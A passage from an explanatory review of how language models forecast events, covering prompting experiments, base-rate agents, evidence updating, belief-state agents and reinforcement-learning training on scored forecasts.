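| Prompt | What it added | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | – | 13.4 |
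| Frequency-based reasoning | Out of 100 similar cases, how many would turn out "yes"? | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Base rate first | Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Chain of thought | Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Multiple reference classes | Estimate several classes and weight them | −0.004 | 13.9 |
| Superforecaster persona | "You are a highly accurate superforecaster" | −0.001 | 17.1 |
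| Overconfidence warning | Be cautious and consider uncertainties | 0.000 | 13.7 |
| Scoring rule | A Brier score will measure your accuracy | +0.006 | 14.8 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior and update on each piece of information | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | Write five candidate answers and pick the best | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Only the last two differed significantly from the control, and both were worse. The persona and the overconfidence warning, which come closest to telling a model to be humble, had no measurable effect. Weighing several reference classes, as the Starship forecaster did, had no clear effect either.

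With 37 comparisons, a few prompts will look helpful by luck, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Their tables seem to apply this correction twice, because the p-values labeled "uncorrected" match corrected ones. For frequency-based reasoning, the test statistic of −2.56 implies an uncorrected p-value of about 0.01, but the table gives 0.128. Going by the test statistics, four prompts, including the two about base rates, would have passed a 5% test before correction, but none passes after correcting once. The paper's conclusion stands, but the evidence that base-rate prompts do nothing is weaker than it appears in the tables.

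Schoenegger and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis that treated every forecast as independent. In it, prompts to reason with frequencies, start with the base rate, or state a guiding principle all helped significantly after correction. This is weak support, because four models' answers to the same question, such as one about Crimea, are not independent evidence.

A second study tested 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions. Some combined the more promising prompts from the first study, and others came from earlier research or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt writers. The researchers added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. No prompt improved accuracy significantly in the main analysis. A prompt that combined all the better ideas from research on people had the best estimated effect, −0.009. Combining "base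 rate first" with step-by-step reasoning had an estimated effect of 0.000, and a longer superforecaster persona changed the score by −0.002. The reasoning models responded much like the others. Because the researchers had chosen prompts from the first study for their performance on the same questions, new questions would have been a harder test.

The only significant effect was again harmful (+0.023) and came from a prompt that superforecasters wrote. The model had to state its odds, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on a final figure.

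### Why did Bayesian reasoning make forecasts worse?

The Bayesian prompt asks models to start from a base rate and revise it, as good forecasters do, but Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning. The published averages allow a rough check on what went wrong.

Write *d* for a forecast's distance above or below 50%, as a fraction, and let *s* be +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. The Brier score of a single forecast is then

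$$0.25 + d^2 - s\,d$$

Moving away from 50% always costs *d*². It earns *s* × *d* back if the move is in the right direction and loses the same amount again if it is in the wrong one. The means and standard deviations of the forecasts give the average *d*² for each prompt, and the change in Brier score (here from the simpler analysis) then gives the rest:

| Prompt | Extra cost of bolder forecasts | Extra credit for direction | Change in Brier score |
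|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate first | 0.012 | 0.028 | −0.016 |
| Chain of thought | 0.017 | 0.033 | −0.016 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 0.027 | 0.002 | +0.025 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | 0.015 | −0.013 | +0.028 |

All four prompts pushed the models' forecasts further from 50%. With the base-rate and step-by-step prompts, the forecasts leaned the right way often enough to offset the harm from the added confidence. The Bayesian prompt moved forecasts the furthest but barely improved how often they leaned the right way, so nearly all of the harm came from unjustified confidence. That fits the imitation theory, but it would also follow from the lack of search tools. The prompt told the models to update on each new piece of information, but they had only what they already remembered and could easily count the same consideration more than once.

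Propose-evaluate-select hurt the forecasts in a different way, by making their direction worse. Picking one of five candidates discards whatever was right in the other four.

The average level of the forecasts may have mattered too. The five prompts with the highest average forecasts, between 47.0% and 47.9%, all had worse estimates than the control, while the three with the lowest, just under 43%, all had better ones. Most questions in forecasting tests resolve as "no". If that was also true of these 100 questions, a prompt could improve the score by lowering every forecast a little, without making the model better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

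### Tests on older and newer models

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) had already run into this problem in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*. They gave PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022, questions from a prediction market among Google employees. The model forecast as of August 1, 2022, when 78 of the questions in the main set were open. When simply asked for a probability, it scored 0.122, slightly better than the employees' 0.133 (lower is better). With a base-rate prompt it scored 0.156, and none of the other strategies beat the simple request.

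PaLM 2's good score owed much to its tendency to give low probabilities. When the researchers gave equal weight to events that happened and events that didn't, the employees scored better, at 0.175, than the model did with the plain prompt (0.196) or the base-rate prompt (0.254). The team suspected that the strategies hurt because explaining an answer raised the model's probabilities in a set where most answers were "no". That explanation doesn't fit the base-rate prompt very well, since that prompt did about as well as the plain one on events that didn't happen and much worse on events that did. It looks more as if the model anchored on a low figure and stayed close to it. PaLM 2 is long obsolete, but the study is a useful warning against treating a good Brier score as forecasting skill.

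The superforecaster persona is still common in forecasting prompts. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, used it with 12 models, which also received summaries of up to 30 news articles per question. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 0.135 (lower is better). Lu also tried a version in which the model wrote a script of the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discussing the question on the day of its outcome. With this prompt, o3 scored 0.199, and most other models also did worse. The prompt described the two experts as never wrong, which does little to encourage humble forecasts. Lu didn't test a version without the persona, so the study doesn't show whether the ordinary persona helped.

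Models from 2026 don't seem to respond much better to advice. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models, again without search, use researchers' published plans for economics experiments to predict effect sizes rather than probabilities. Prompting GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra to consider the relevant literature as a structured reference class did not systematically improve their predictions. These models already did much better than a simple base rate. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers.

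On questions about world events, models without search have a smaller lead over the base rate. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six Claude and Qwen models only the text of prediction-market questions. On events after the models' training data ended, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which beat the base rate by 0.024 to 0.033. The larger of the two Qwen models did not beat it significantly.

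### Do models neglect base rates?

Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 9 in 108 chance of being ill, or about 8%. People often conclude that the chance is 90%, a mistake psychologists call "base-rate neglect".

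Language models have neglected base rates too. *CogBias* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 did so about as often as people do, and other work in which restating a problem in counts, as above, helped models as it helps people. That may be why frequency-based reasoning had the best estimated effect of the 37 prompts. Newer models handle such problems better. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that models used a stated base rate quite accurately when asked to reason. But the same models judged a person incompetent and immoral who had drawn the same kind of conclusion from a base rate. So a model can use base rates in its own calculations without endorsing their use in general.

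Forecasting is harder than these puzzles because nobody states the base rate. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested models without stated base rates on 60 everyday scenarios, asking separately for the chance that something would turn out well and the chance that it wouldn't. If the two answers add up to 110%, the model has a "skew" of +10. Fourteen of 16 models had a positive skew, including GPT-5.4 at +10.0, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had skews of −5.1 and −7.7.

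Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimism, but their formula doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A model that gives 60% for passing an exam and 50% for failing it has a skew of +10, and so does one that gives 50% for passing and 60% for failing. A very optimistic model that gave 95% for passing and 5% for failing would have a skew of zero. The skew measures a lean towards whichever outcome the question names, which is in effect a lean towards "yes". Pratt and colleagues ran much the same test on PaLM 2 by rewording events as their opposites. The model's average forecasts for the two versions were 25% and 60%, a skew of about −14.

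The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found the same with yes/no logic questions, where some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Telling every model to lower its forecasts would improve some models' forecasts and make others' worse.

When Cho and Koshiyama put the base rate in the scenario, for instance by stating that a school accepts 25% of applicants, the skew disappeared in every model. A written warning about optimism removed only about a third of it in GPT-5.4, the one model they tried it on. Copying a stated number takes little reasoning, but the results suggest that a model benefits more from being given a base rate than from being reminded that base rates matter.

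### Agents that calculate the base rate

An agent with a search engine and a way to run code can get the number for itself. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built such an agent, called AuditForecast. It works in three stages:

1. After a quick search for context, the agent chooses a statistical model that suits the question, looks up the inputs the model needs, and calculates a starting probability in code.
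2. It searches for developments that this calculation leaves out, and drops or merges any that overlap.
3. It gives each remaining development a number for how far it should shift the odds, and a fixed formula combines them.

When asked whether a share price would finish in a certain range, the agent nearly always assumed that the price moves at random with typical volatility, and calculated how often it would finish there. This is a base rate in a broad sense, since it gives the frequency of the outcome in ordinary conditions.

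Cao and colleagues compared AuditForecast with an ordinary search agent running on the same language model, using questions that closed in April and May 2026. Two of the sources were the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, and the third was FutureX, a collection of forecasting questions for AI agents. These are the Brier scores:

| | Polymarket | Kalshi | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary search agent | 0.1342 | 0.1028 | 0.1274 |
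| GPT-5.4, AuditForecast | 0.1225 | 0.0870 | 0.0922 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary search agent | 0.1603 | 0.1699 | 0.1671 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, AuditForecast | 0.1420 | 0.1284 | 0.1324 |

These gains of 9 to 28% are much larger than any prompt achieved in the tests without search, but they are uneven. GPT-5.4 improved a lot on cryptocurrency prices, where a standard formula exists, but hardly at all on Polymarket's sports questions (0.2538 to 0.2517). On FutureX, more than half of its gain came from about a tenth of the questions, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini barely improved.

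Most of the accuracy seems to come from the first stage. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, GPT-5.4's starting probability alone scored 0.098, and later adjustments only improved that to 0.094. Two specialised time-series forecasting systems scored about 0.124 on the same questions. Choosing the statistical model before searching also seemed to help. In a small test on 37 questions, the agent scored 0.080 with this order and 0.088 when it searched first. Choosing the model first also halved the number of searches.

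Cao and colleagues had another language model compare GPT-5.4's adjustments on share-price questions with what happened afterwards. The judging model rated 73% of the adjustments as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size. The rest were far more often too large than too small, so the agent gave too much weight to the particulars of the case, as many people do, though to a lesser degree. Because the judging model knew the outcomes, it may have rated reasonable forecasts unfairly, but hindsight would not obviously make adjustments look too large rather than too small.

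AuditForecast follows nearly the same recipe as the Bayesian prompt that hurt forecasts so much in 2025, but it uses a newer model, has fresh information, does the arithmetic in code and checks for double counting. No experiment has changed these one at a time on the same questions. In the 37-question test, letting GPT-5.4 choose the final probability instead of using the formula worsened the score from 0.076 to 0.082, but with so few questions, that difference could easily be luck.

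### Why an hour helps people more than a paragraph helps a model

The two base-rate prompts improved the models' Brier scores by an estimated 5 to 7%, similar to the 6 to 11% improvement people got from the Good Judgment Project's course. But the people's improvement lasted over four years and hundreds of questions, while the models' mostly disappeared when the researchers combined the prompts and tested them again.

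One likely reason is that the models' training data already included this advice, since books and articles about superforecasting are all over the internet. A model that can solve base-rate puzzles gains little from a sentence recommending base rates. The step-by-step prompt, which didn't mention base rates, had the same estimated benefit as "base rate first". Perhaps both helped mainly by making the model reason before it answered, which newer models do anyway. Many of the human volunteers, in contrast, may never have had the method explained to them before the course.

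Lack of information is probably the bigger obstacle. The human forecasters could read the news and look up how often things had happened. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, when Starship had flown once and failed to reach space, so it could have found a record of only zero out of one if told to start from the historical frequency. In *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 12 models forecast the same events with and without a news archive and a tool for running code, and all 12 did better with them. GPT-5.5's score improved by 19%, from 0.698 to 0.564 on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better. The experiment doesn't show how much of that improvement came from base rates, but no change in prompt wording has come close to matching it.

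After their hour of instruction, the human forecasters also spent months making forecasts and seeing their scores, whereas a prompted model starts afresh on every question. Practice alone can't explain the benefit of the course, because the untrained volunteers had just as much of it, but it may have taught the trained ones how to apply what they had heard.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough comparison of instruction and practice for models. Both versions started from GLM-4.5-Air and could search dated news and calculate base rates in code. One followed a structured forecasting procedure called BLF, with no further training. The other practised on 1,028 past events and received a reward based on its Brier score. On the first test, the procedure lowered the error from 0.731 to 0.671, and practice lowered it to 0.626. On the second, the procedure lowered it from 0.612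 to 0.592, and practice lowered it to 0.528. The gain from the procedure was a little over half the gain from practice on the first test and about a quarter on the second.

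## Do models revise their forecasts well as evidence arrives?

The Good Judgment Project's best forecasters started from base rates and practised incremental updating, revising their forecasts often and usually in small steps. A language model that can search the news could do the same every day. In tests so far, some models have hardly changed their forecasts in response to news, and others have changed them too much. One of the more successful designs makes each forecast without referring to its earlier ones.

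### How good human forecasters update

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the project's four years. They measured three habits. Frequency is the number of different forecasts a person makes on a question, including the first. Magnitude is the average size of the changes between them. Confirmation propensity is the share of a person's forecasts that repeat their previous one.

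Suppose someone gives a 25% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose the Syrian presidency by a certain date. She later enters 25% again, then 45%, then 9%. Her frequency is 3, her magnitude is 28 points (the average of her 20-point and 36-point changes), and one of her four forecasts, the repeated 25%, is a confirmation.

The main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. They averaged two forecasts per question and moved 20 points at a time. Superforecasters, who worked in teams, averaged 5.1 forecasts and moved 11 points. To keep luck on particular questions from linking habits with accuracy, Atanasov and colleagues measured people's habits on a random half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. Splitting the 515 at the median on frequency and magnitude gives four groups (Brier scores run from 0 to 2):

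| Changes to forecasts | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small, infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

People who made small, frequent changes were the best calibrated and had the highest resolution. Confirming one's own forecasts was associated with slightly lower accuracy. Making small changes and updating often seem to work differently. People who made small changes were already more accurate on their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started out no better than anyone else but became more accurate than others later.

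The evidence above is correlational, and the experimental evidence is narrower. The project assigned training at random, and trained forecasters' revisions were 12% smaller than untrained forecasters' (p = 0.012). Trained forecasters also made 15% more forecasts per question, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075). Training therefore probably moved people towards incremental updating. A small doubt remains because the sample leaves out people who rarely revised, and training may have affected who was left out.

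It is much less clear whether the smaller changes made anyone more accurate. A statistical analysis attributed 29% of the training's benefit to them, with a 95% interval of 9 to 55%. But nobody assigned people to make smaller changes, and a course that improved first forecasts would shrink later corrections anyway. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that base rates also led to smaller changes, because a forecaster who starts from stable historical rates gives each headline less weight. They point to the 2016 US election, when the website FiveThirtyEight's model that combined polls with economic indicators moved less than its model that used polls alone.

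Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's forecasts with the updates made larger or smaller. Shrinking the updates made people's final forecasts up to 4% worse, and enlarging them by 20 to 30% made the final forecasts 0.3% better. They therefore warn against simply telling forecasters to make small updates.

### How far should a piece of news move a forecast?

Bayes' rule gives the answer in principle, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

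$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the event is coming})}{P(\text{evidence if it is not})}$$

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a prime minister will resign this year at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Then a senior ally criticizes the prime minister in public. The forecaster judges such criticism 1.5 times as likely if a resignation is coming as if one isn't. The new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and the new probability is 0.375/1.375, or about 27%. A leaked resignation letter might be 40 times as likely, which would raise the forecast from 20% to about 91%.

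A seven-point change is right after the criticism, which is weak evidence, but would be a serious mistake after the letter. If a second newspaper then repeats the story about the ally, the likelihood ratio for that report is close to 1, and she should barely change her forecast.

The rule also limits what a forecaster can expect of her own future forecasts. Suppose the ally has a 60% chance of speaking out this month if a resignation is coming and a 40% chance if not. Overall, that makes the chance of criticism 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 44%. If it comes, she will go up to 27.3%, and if it doesn't, she will go down to 14.3%. Her expected forecast at the end of the month is

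$$0.44 \times 27.3\% + 0.56 \times 14.3\% = 20\%$$

which is where she is now. This always holds for a rational forecaster. If she expected to be at 25% next month, she would already have reason to say 25% today. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

A forecaster who never moves would pass this test too, so it helps to know how much movement to expect. The economists Augenblick and Rabin worked out a benchmark. If a rational forecaster starts at probability *p*, the squares of her forecast changes, including the last jump to 0 or 100% when the outcome is known, add up on average to *p*(1−*p*). For a 20% forecast, that is 0.16. A single jump at the end satisfies this, since 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, and so would about a hundred changes of four points each. The right step size therefore depends on whether evidence arrives gradually or all at once, as when a company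 publishes the results of a drug trial.

By this benchmark, the average forecaster in Atanasov and colleagues' data changed their forecasts too much, and only those who made small changes moved about the right amount. This seems to conflict with the replay, where slightly larger changes would have helped. Perhaps people changed their forecasts without good reason, but changed them too little in response to real news.

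### Do models move too little or too much?

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduced EvolveCast, a test with 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. The questions come from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The researchers treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the week before the comment, and kept the one closest to it in meaning. Each model made one forecast as of the day the question opened, without news, and another as of the article's date, with a snippet of the article in the prompt. The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast between those dates. They preferred this standard to the final outcome because a sensible forecast of an unlikely event should stay low even if the event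 later happens.

The researchers conclude that models often move in the right direction but too little, though their figures only weakly support the claim about direction. When the models stated their confidence before and after the news, the direction of change ("up", "down" or "no change") matched the crowd's in only 22 to 35% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing. When the researchers asked only for the direction, the best model matched the crowd in 49% of cases.

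The rating scale explains some of this. Models rated likelihood from 1 to 10, so they could not move by less than about ten percentage points, while any change in the crowd's forecast counted as a move, however small. The researchers also rescaled the crowd's probabilities with a formula that turns 100% into 73%, which makes it hard to compare the size of the models' moves with the crowd's.

The crowd is also a problematic standard because, by the article's date, it had seen everything published since the question opened, while the model had seen one snippet. A rational model would therefore often have changed its forecast less than the crowd did. Giving the models all the news in order should have narrowed this gap, but the best model's agreement with the crowd on direction fell from 49% to 44%. This suggests the models have trouble combining evidence, though they had between 1.5 and 8 billion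 parameters (internal weights), and leading models are far larger.

Tests that include larger models have found the opposite fault, overreaction. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged scientific hypotheses as evidence appeared one item at a time. Leading models ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones, but their probabilities moved further than the outcomes justified. Their answers also depended on the order of the evidence, which should not matter under Bayes' rule. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that, when choosing which experiments to run next, every model tested overreacted to new data on every dataset.

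A third kind of test gives the model no new evidence and tracks how its position shifts as it reasons. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a judging model read each stage of another model's reasoning and estimate how likely the text made the event sound. They then fitted a line:

$$\text{change in belief} = M \times \text{starting belief} + \text{constant}$$

For a rational reasoner, *M* is zero, because the starting belief should not predict how the belief will change. A positive *M* means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. With step-by-step reasoning, *M* was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups.

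The drift averaged 0.037 per reasoning step on forecasts, enough to move two forecasts that start at 30% and 80% almost two points further apart with each step. It averaged 0.103 on contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072.

A model that starts cautiously and grows more confident for good reasons would also have a positive *M*. But the set-ups with scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores, so the extra confidence was mostly unjustified. Noise in the judging model's readings is unlikely to have created the effect, because if the judge rates an opening too high by accident, its next reading will probably be lower, which reduces *M*.

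Both results would follow if models give too much weight to the newest text, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. In the scientific tests, that text was a new result, and the model overweighted it. In He and colleagues' tests, it was the model's own writing, and the model built on it. AuditForecast, the agent that calculates a base rate first, also fits this explanation, since its later adjustments were more often too large than too small. No experiment has checked the explanation on a single set of questions.

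### Three months of daily news

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) presents a test closer to what human forecasters did. It replays the news from December 24, 2025 to late March 2026, one day at a time. Agents get 330 questions drawn from Al Jazeera's reporting and can search millions of articles published up to the simulated date. They must think of the possible answers themselves, and they choose which forecasts to revise and when. The Brier skill score is 1 for a fully confident right answer, 0 for no answer, and −1 for full confidence in a wrong one.

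GPT-5.5 did best, with its top answer right about 25% of the time. Its updates on who would become Nepal's prime minister followed Polymarket's odds closely but a little late, partly because its news archive had no social media posts. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then advanced the calendar without revising them, until the researchers added instructions encouraging revision.

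Two variations show how much GPT-5.5 gained from the news and how much it missed:

| How GPT-5.5 forecast | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| In the simulation, with no new articles after the start | 17.9% |
| In the simulation, with new articles every day | 24.8% |
| Asked afresh about each question, one day before its answer came out | 31.2% |

So the model did better when it had no past forecast to revise. Some of that gap may have arisen because the simulated agent didn't revisit some questions, rather than because it stuck to its old forecasts when it did. The agent had to choose which of its many open questions to revisit, while the fresh test gave the model each question in turn.

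In another experiment, Goel and colleagues tested anchoring more directly by giving every agent the opening forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. The agents could see their negative scores as questions resolved, but none recovered enough to reach zero, the skill score for answering nothing. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had all earned positive scores when they began from their own forecasts. The agents had three months and a full news archive to improve the forecasts they were given, though a person who inherits a colleague's bad forecasts might struggle as well.

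Goel and colleagues also tested three models without the ability to write notes, and all three did worse. Agents used notes to record past reasoning and lessons from resolved questions, which sometimes kept them from abandoning a sensible forecast after a weak search result. But they also treated their old notes as established fact, which led to overconfident mistakes.

### Writing the belief down

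If a model struggles to keep track of its view as search results accumulate, writing the view down may help. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one version of this approach, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF). At each of up to ten steps, the model writes a "belief state" and chooses its next search or other action. The belief state contains a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side, and any open questions.

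Murphy ran the same agent with and without the belief state on about 400 questions from ForecastBench. He reports a "Brier index", which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher values are better, and always answering 50% gives 50.

| | Without belief state | Change with it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
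| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.00 |

The belief state helped both Gemini models but made no difference for GPT-5.4. Nearly all the benefit came on questions from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites, where the prompt included the crowd's current forecast. On those questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without a belief state, below the 81.5 it would have scored by repeating the crowd's forecast. With the belief state it scored 84.2. Measured as an ordinary Brier score, its error fell from about 0.045 to 0.025.

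Murphy doesn't know why only the Gemini models benefited. He notes that their forecasts became much more consistent across runs, and that a written summary may also have led to better searches. The written state may have kept the models from drifting away from a good starting number.

Writing down a probability did not make the model's updates Bayesian. Murphy shows one run on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The model started at 50%, fell to 5% after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail, and jumped to 65% on learning of President Trump's executive order and Google's new map label. It stayed at 65% for seven more steps, then submitted 28%. The site did not make the change in time. The squared changes in probability, including the last one from 28% to zero, add up to 0.78, compared with an average of 0.25 for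 a rational forecaster who starts at 50%. One run can exceed the average by bad luck, but the drop from 65% to 28% came from the model's late recognition that the site used old static maps, not from a new discovery.

Murphy also tried calculating the updates with Bayes' rule. For each batch of search results, he asked Gemini 3 Flash to rate from 0 to 10 how typical they would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical if it were not. He added 0.5 to each rating and divided the first by the second to estimate the likelihood ratio, so ratings of 6 and 4 give 6.5/4.5, or 1.44. Because search results overlap, he reduced each ratio's effect by raising it to a power below 1. A power of 0.35 worked best, and with it a ratio of 1.44 moves a 20% forecast only to 22%.

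On 80 questions with identical evidence, the best version of this method scored 65.7, while the model's unaided updating scored 70.4 and ignoring the evidence scored 63.1. The formula did worse than unaided updating even though Murphy chose the power that suited these questions best. As with the Bayesian prompt that made forecasts worse, the problem seems to be the model's estimates of how strong the evidence is, which Bayes' rule can't correct.

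BLF normally keeps all the old search results alongside the belief state. Murphy tried a version that kept only the latest state and result, and it scored 75.1 against 72.7 on 92 questions, a difference that could be chance. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that discards old search results by design. Whenever the agent finishes a line of inquiry, it can use a tool called "fold" to record its current probabilities and reasons, the evidence found, the searches made and what remains to be done. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from the question and its summary.

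Without any training, this improved the Brier score of Qwen3.6-35B from 0.221 to 0.193 on 126 Polymarket questions, where the market scored 0.134. The model picked the right side on only two more questions (90 instead of 88), so the gain came mainly from better probabilities. Chai and colleagues then trained the agent by rewarding sound reasoning regardless of the outcomes. They report that forecasts generally improved between the first belief state and the last. In one case, the agent found a report of a high in Airbnb's share price and revised its forecast after checking whether the high fell within the dates the question covered.

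### Scoring one event at several dates

Human forecasters in the tournaments received a score for every day a question was open. Ye and colleagues trained their agent, AlphaBet, on past events in a similar way. It forecast each event at about four dates on average, using only the news available by each date, and each forecast received its own score once the outcome was known. Scoring every forecast against the same outcome is fair because the Brier score rewards honest reporting at every date.

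For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained a second version on the same events with one date each, spread evenly over early, middle and late stages, and with the same amount of computation per training step. A third version forecast at several dates and carried a notebook from one date to the next, with its current belief, the evidence and the open questions. These are their multi-class Brier scores:

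| | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| One date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Several dates, no notebook | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Several dates, with notebook | 0.630 | 0.545 |

Training on several dates helped most when the outcome was still far off. On Forecast-Dojo it improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

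The notebook did not help. Ye and colleagues plausibly suggest that this was because the training rewarded each date separately, so a useful note earned no direct credit for improving a later forecast. The training therefore did little to teach the model what was worth writing down. They leave a reward that accounts for later dates to future work.

The best version of AlphaBet therefore searches and judges afresh at each date, with no record of its earlier forecasts, rather than revising them as people do. It may have learned how to forecast from early, incomplete evidence, since training on several dates gave it nearly four times as many different situations to practise on. FutureSim's agents benefited from notes, but they had hundreds of questions to manage over three months, and their notes also included lessons from questions already settled.

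Starting each forecast afresh adds noise that a Brier score only partly shows. In Murphy's tests without a belief state, Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts on market questions had an average standard deviation of 9.4 points between runs on the same question and date. The gap between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so an overnight rise from 40% to 53% could reflect news or just variation between runs. With the belief state, the corresponding figure is about 4 points.

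## What happens when models are trained on scored forecasts?

AlphaBet gained more from practising on past events than from following a forecasting procedure. In this kind of practice, called outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model forecasts events whose outcomes researchers know but hide from it, and training makes the reasoning behind its better-scoring forecasts more likely. This training is the nearest equivalent to the Good Judgment Project volunteers' months of scored forecasts. In most experiments it has made models better calibrated, with smaller gains in their ability to tell which events will happen. Both effects depend on how researchers turn scores into changes to the model and on whether the outcomes stay hidden.

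### One question, several forecasts

Training on a single question works like this:

1. The researchers take a question that has since been settled and pick a date before anyone knew the answer.
2. They give the model only information published by that date.
3. The model reasons its way to a forecast several times, usually between 4 and 16. Its text is partly random, so the forecasts differ.
4. A scoring rule rewards each forecast according to the outcome.
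5. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The result is the forecast's "advantage".
6. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that text leading to a positive advantage becomes more likely and text leading to a negative one becomes less likely.

Suppose four attempts at a question produce forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event doesn't happen. With the Brier score as the reward (its sign flipped so that higher is better), they earn −0.04, −0.16, −0.36 and −0.64. The average is −0.30, which gives the advantages in the second column:

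| Forecast | Advantage if the event doesn't happen | Advantage if it happens | Average if 40% of such events happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.02 |
| 40% | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| 60% | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| 80% | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.10 |

Training reinforces the 20% forecast most strongly, even if 40% was the best estimate anyone could have made. A single question can therefore easily push the model in the wrong direction. The last column shows what happens over many similar questions when 40% of the events occur. The 20% forecast gains 0.26 on six questions in ten but loses 0.34 on the other four, so its gains and losses nearly cancel out. The 40% forecast has the highest average advantage, although nobody told the model that 40% was right.

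This works because the Brier score is strictly proper, so forecasting the true frequency gives the best average reward. Subtracting the group average doesn't change that, because it shifts every reward in the group by the same amount. It removes the effect of luck that the forecasts share. When something surprising happens, all the forecasts get poor rewards, and without the subtraction, training would discourage even the most sensible reasoning in the group.

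The method needs many questions because the outcome of any single one is a noisy signal. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a position paper, lists this noise as one of three main obstacles to large-scale training of forecasters. The reward also depends only on the final number, but training adjusts all the reasoning that led to it, so it also reinforces bad arguments that happen to end in good forecasts.

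### A common extra step that teaches overconfidence

The most common algorithm for this kind of training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). After subtracting the average, its original form also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps the adjustments at a steady size. This would do no harm with the four forecasts above, because the standard deviation is 0.23 whether or not the event happens, but it causes problems when the forecasts aren't centred on 50%.

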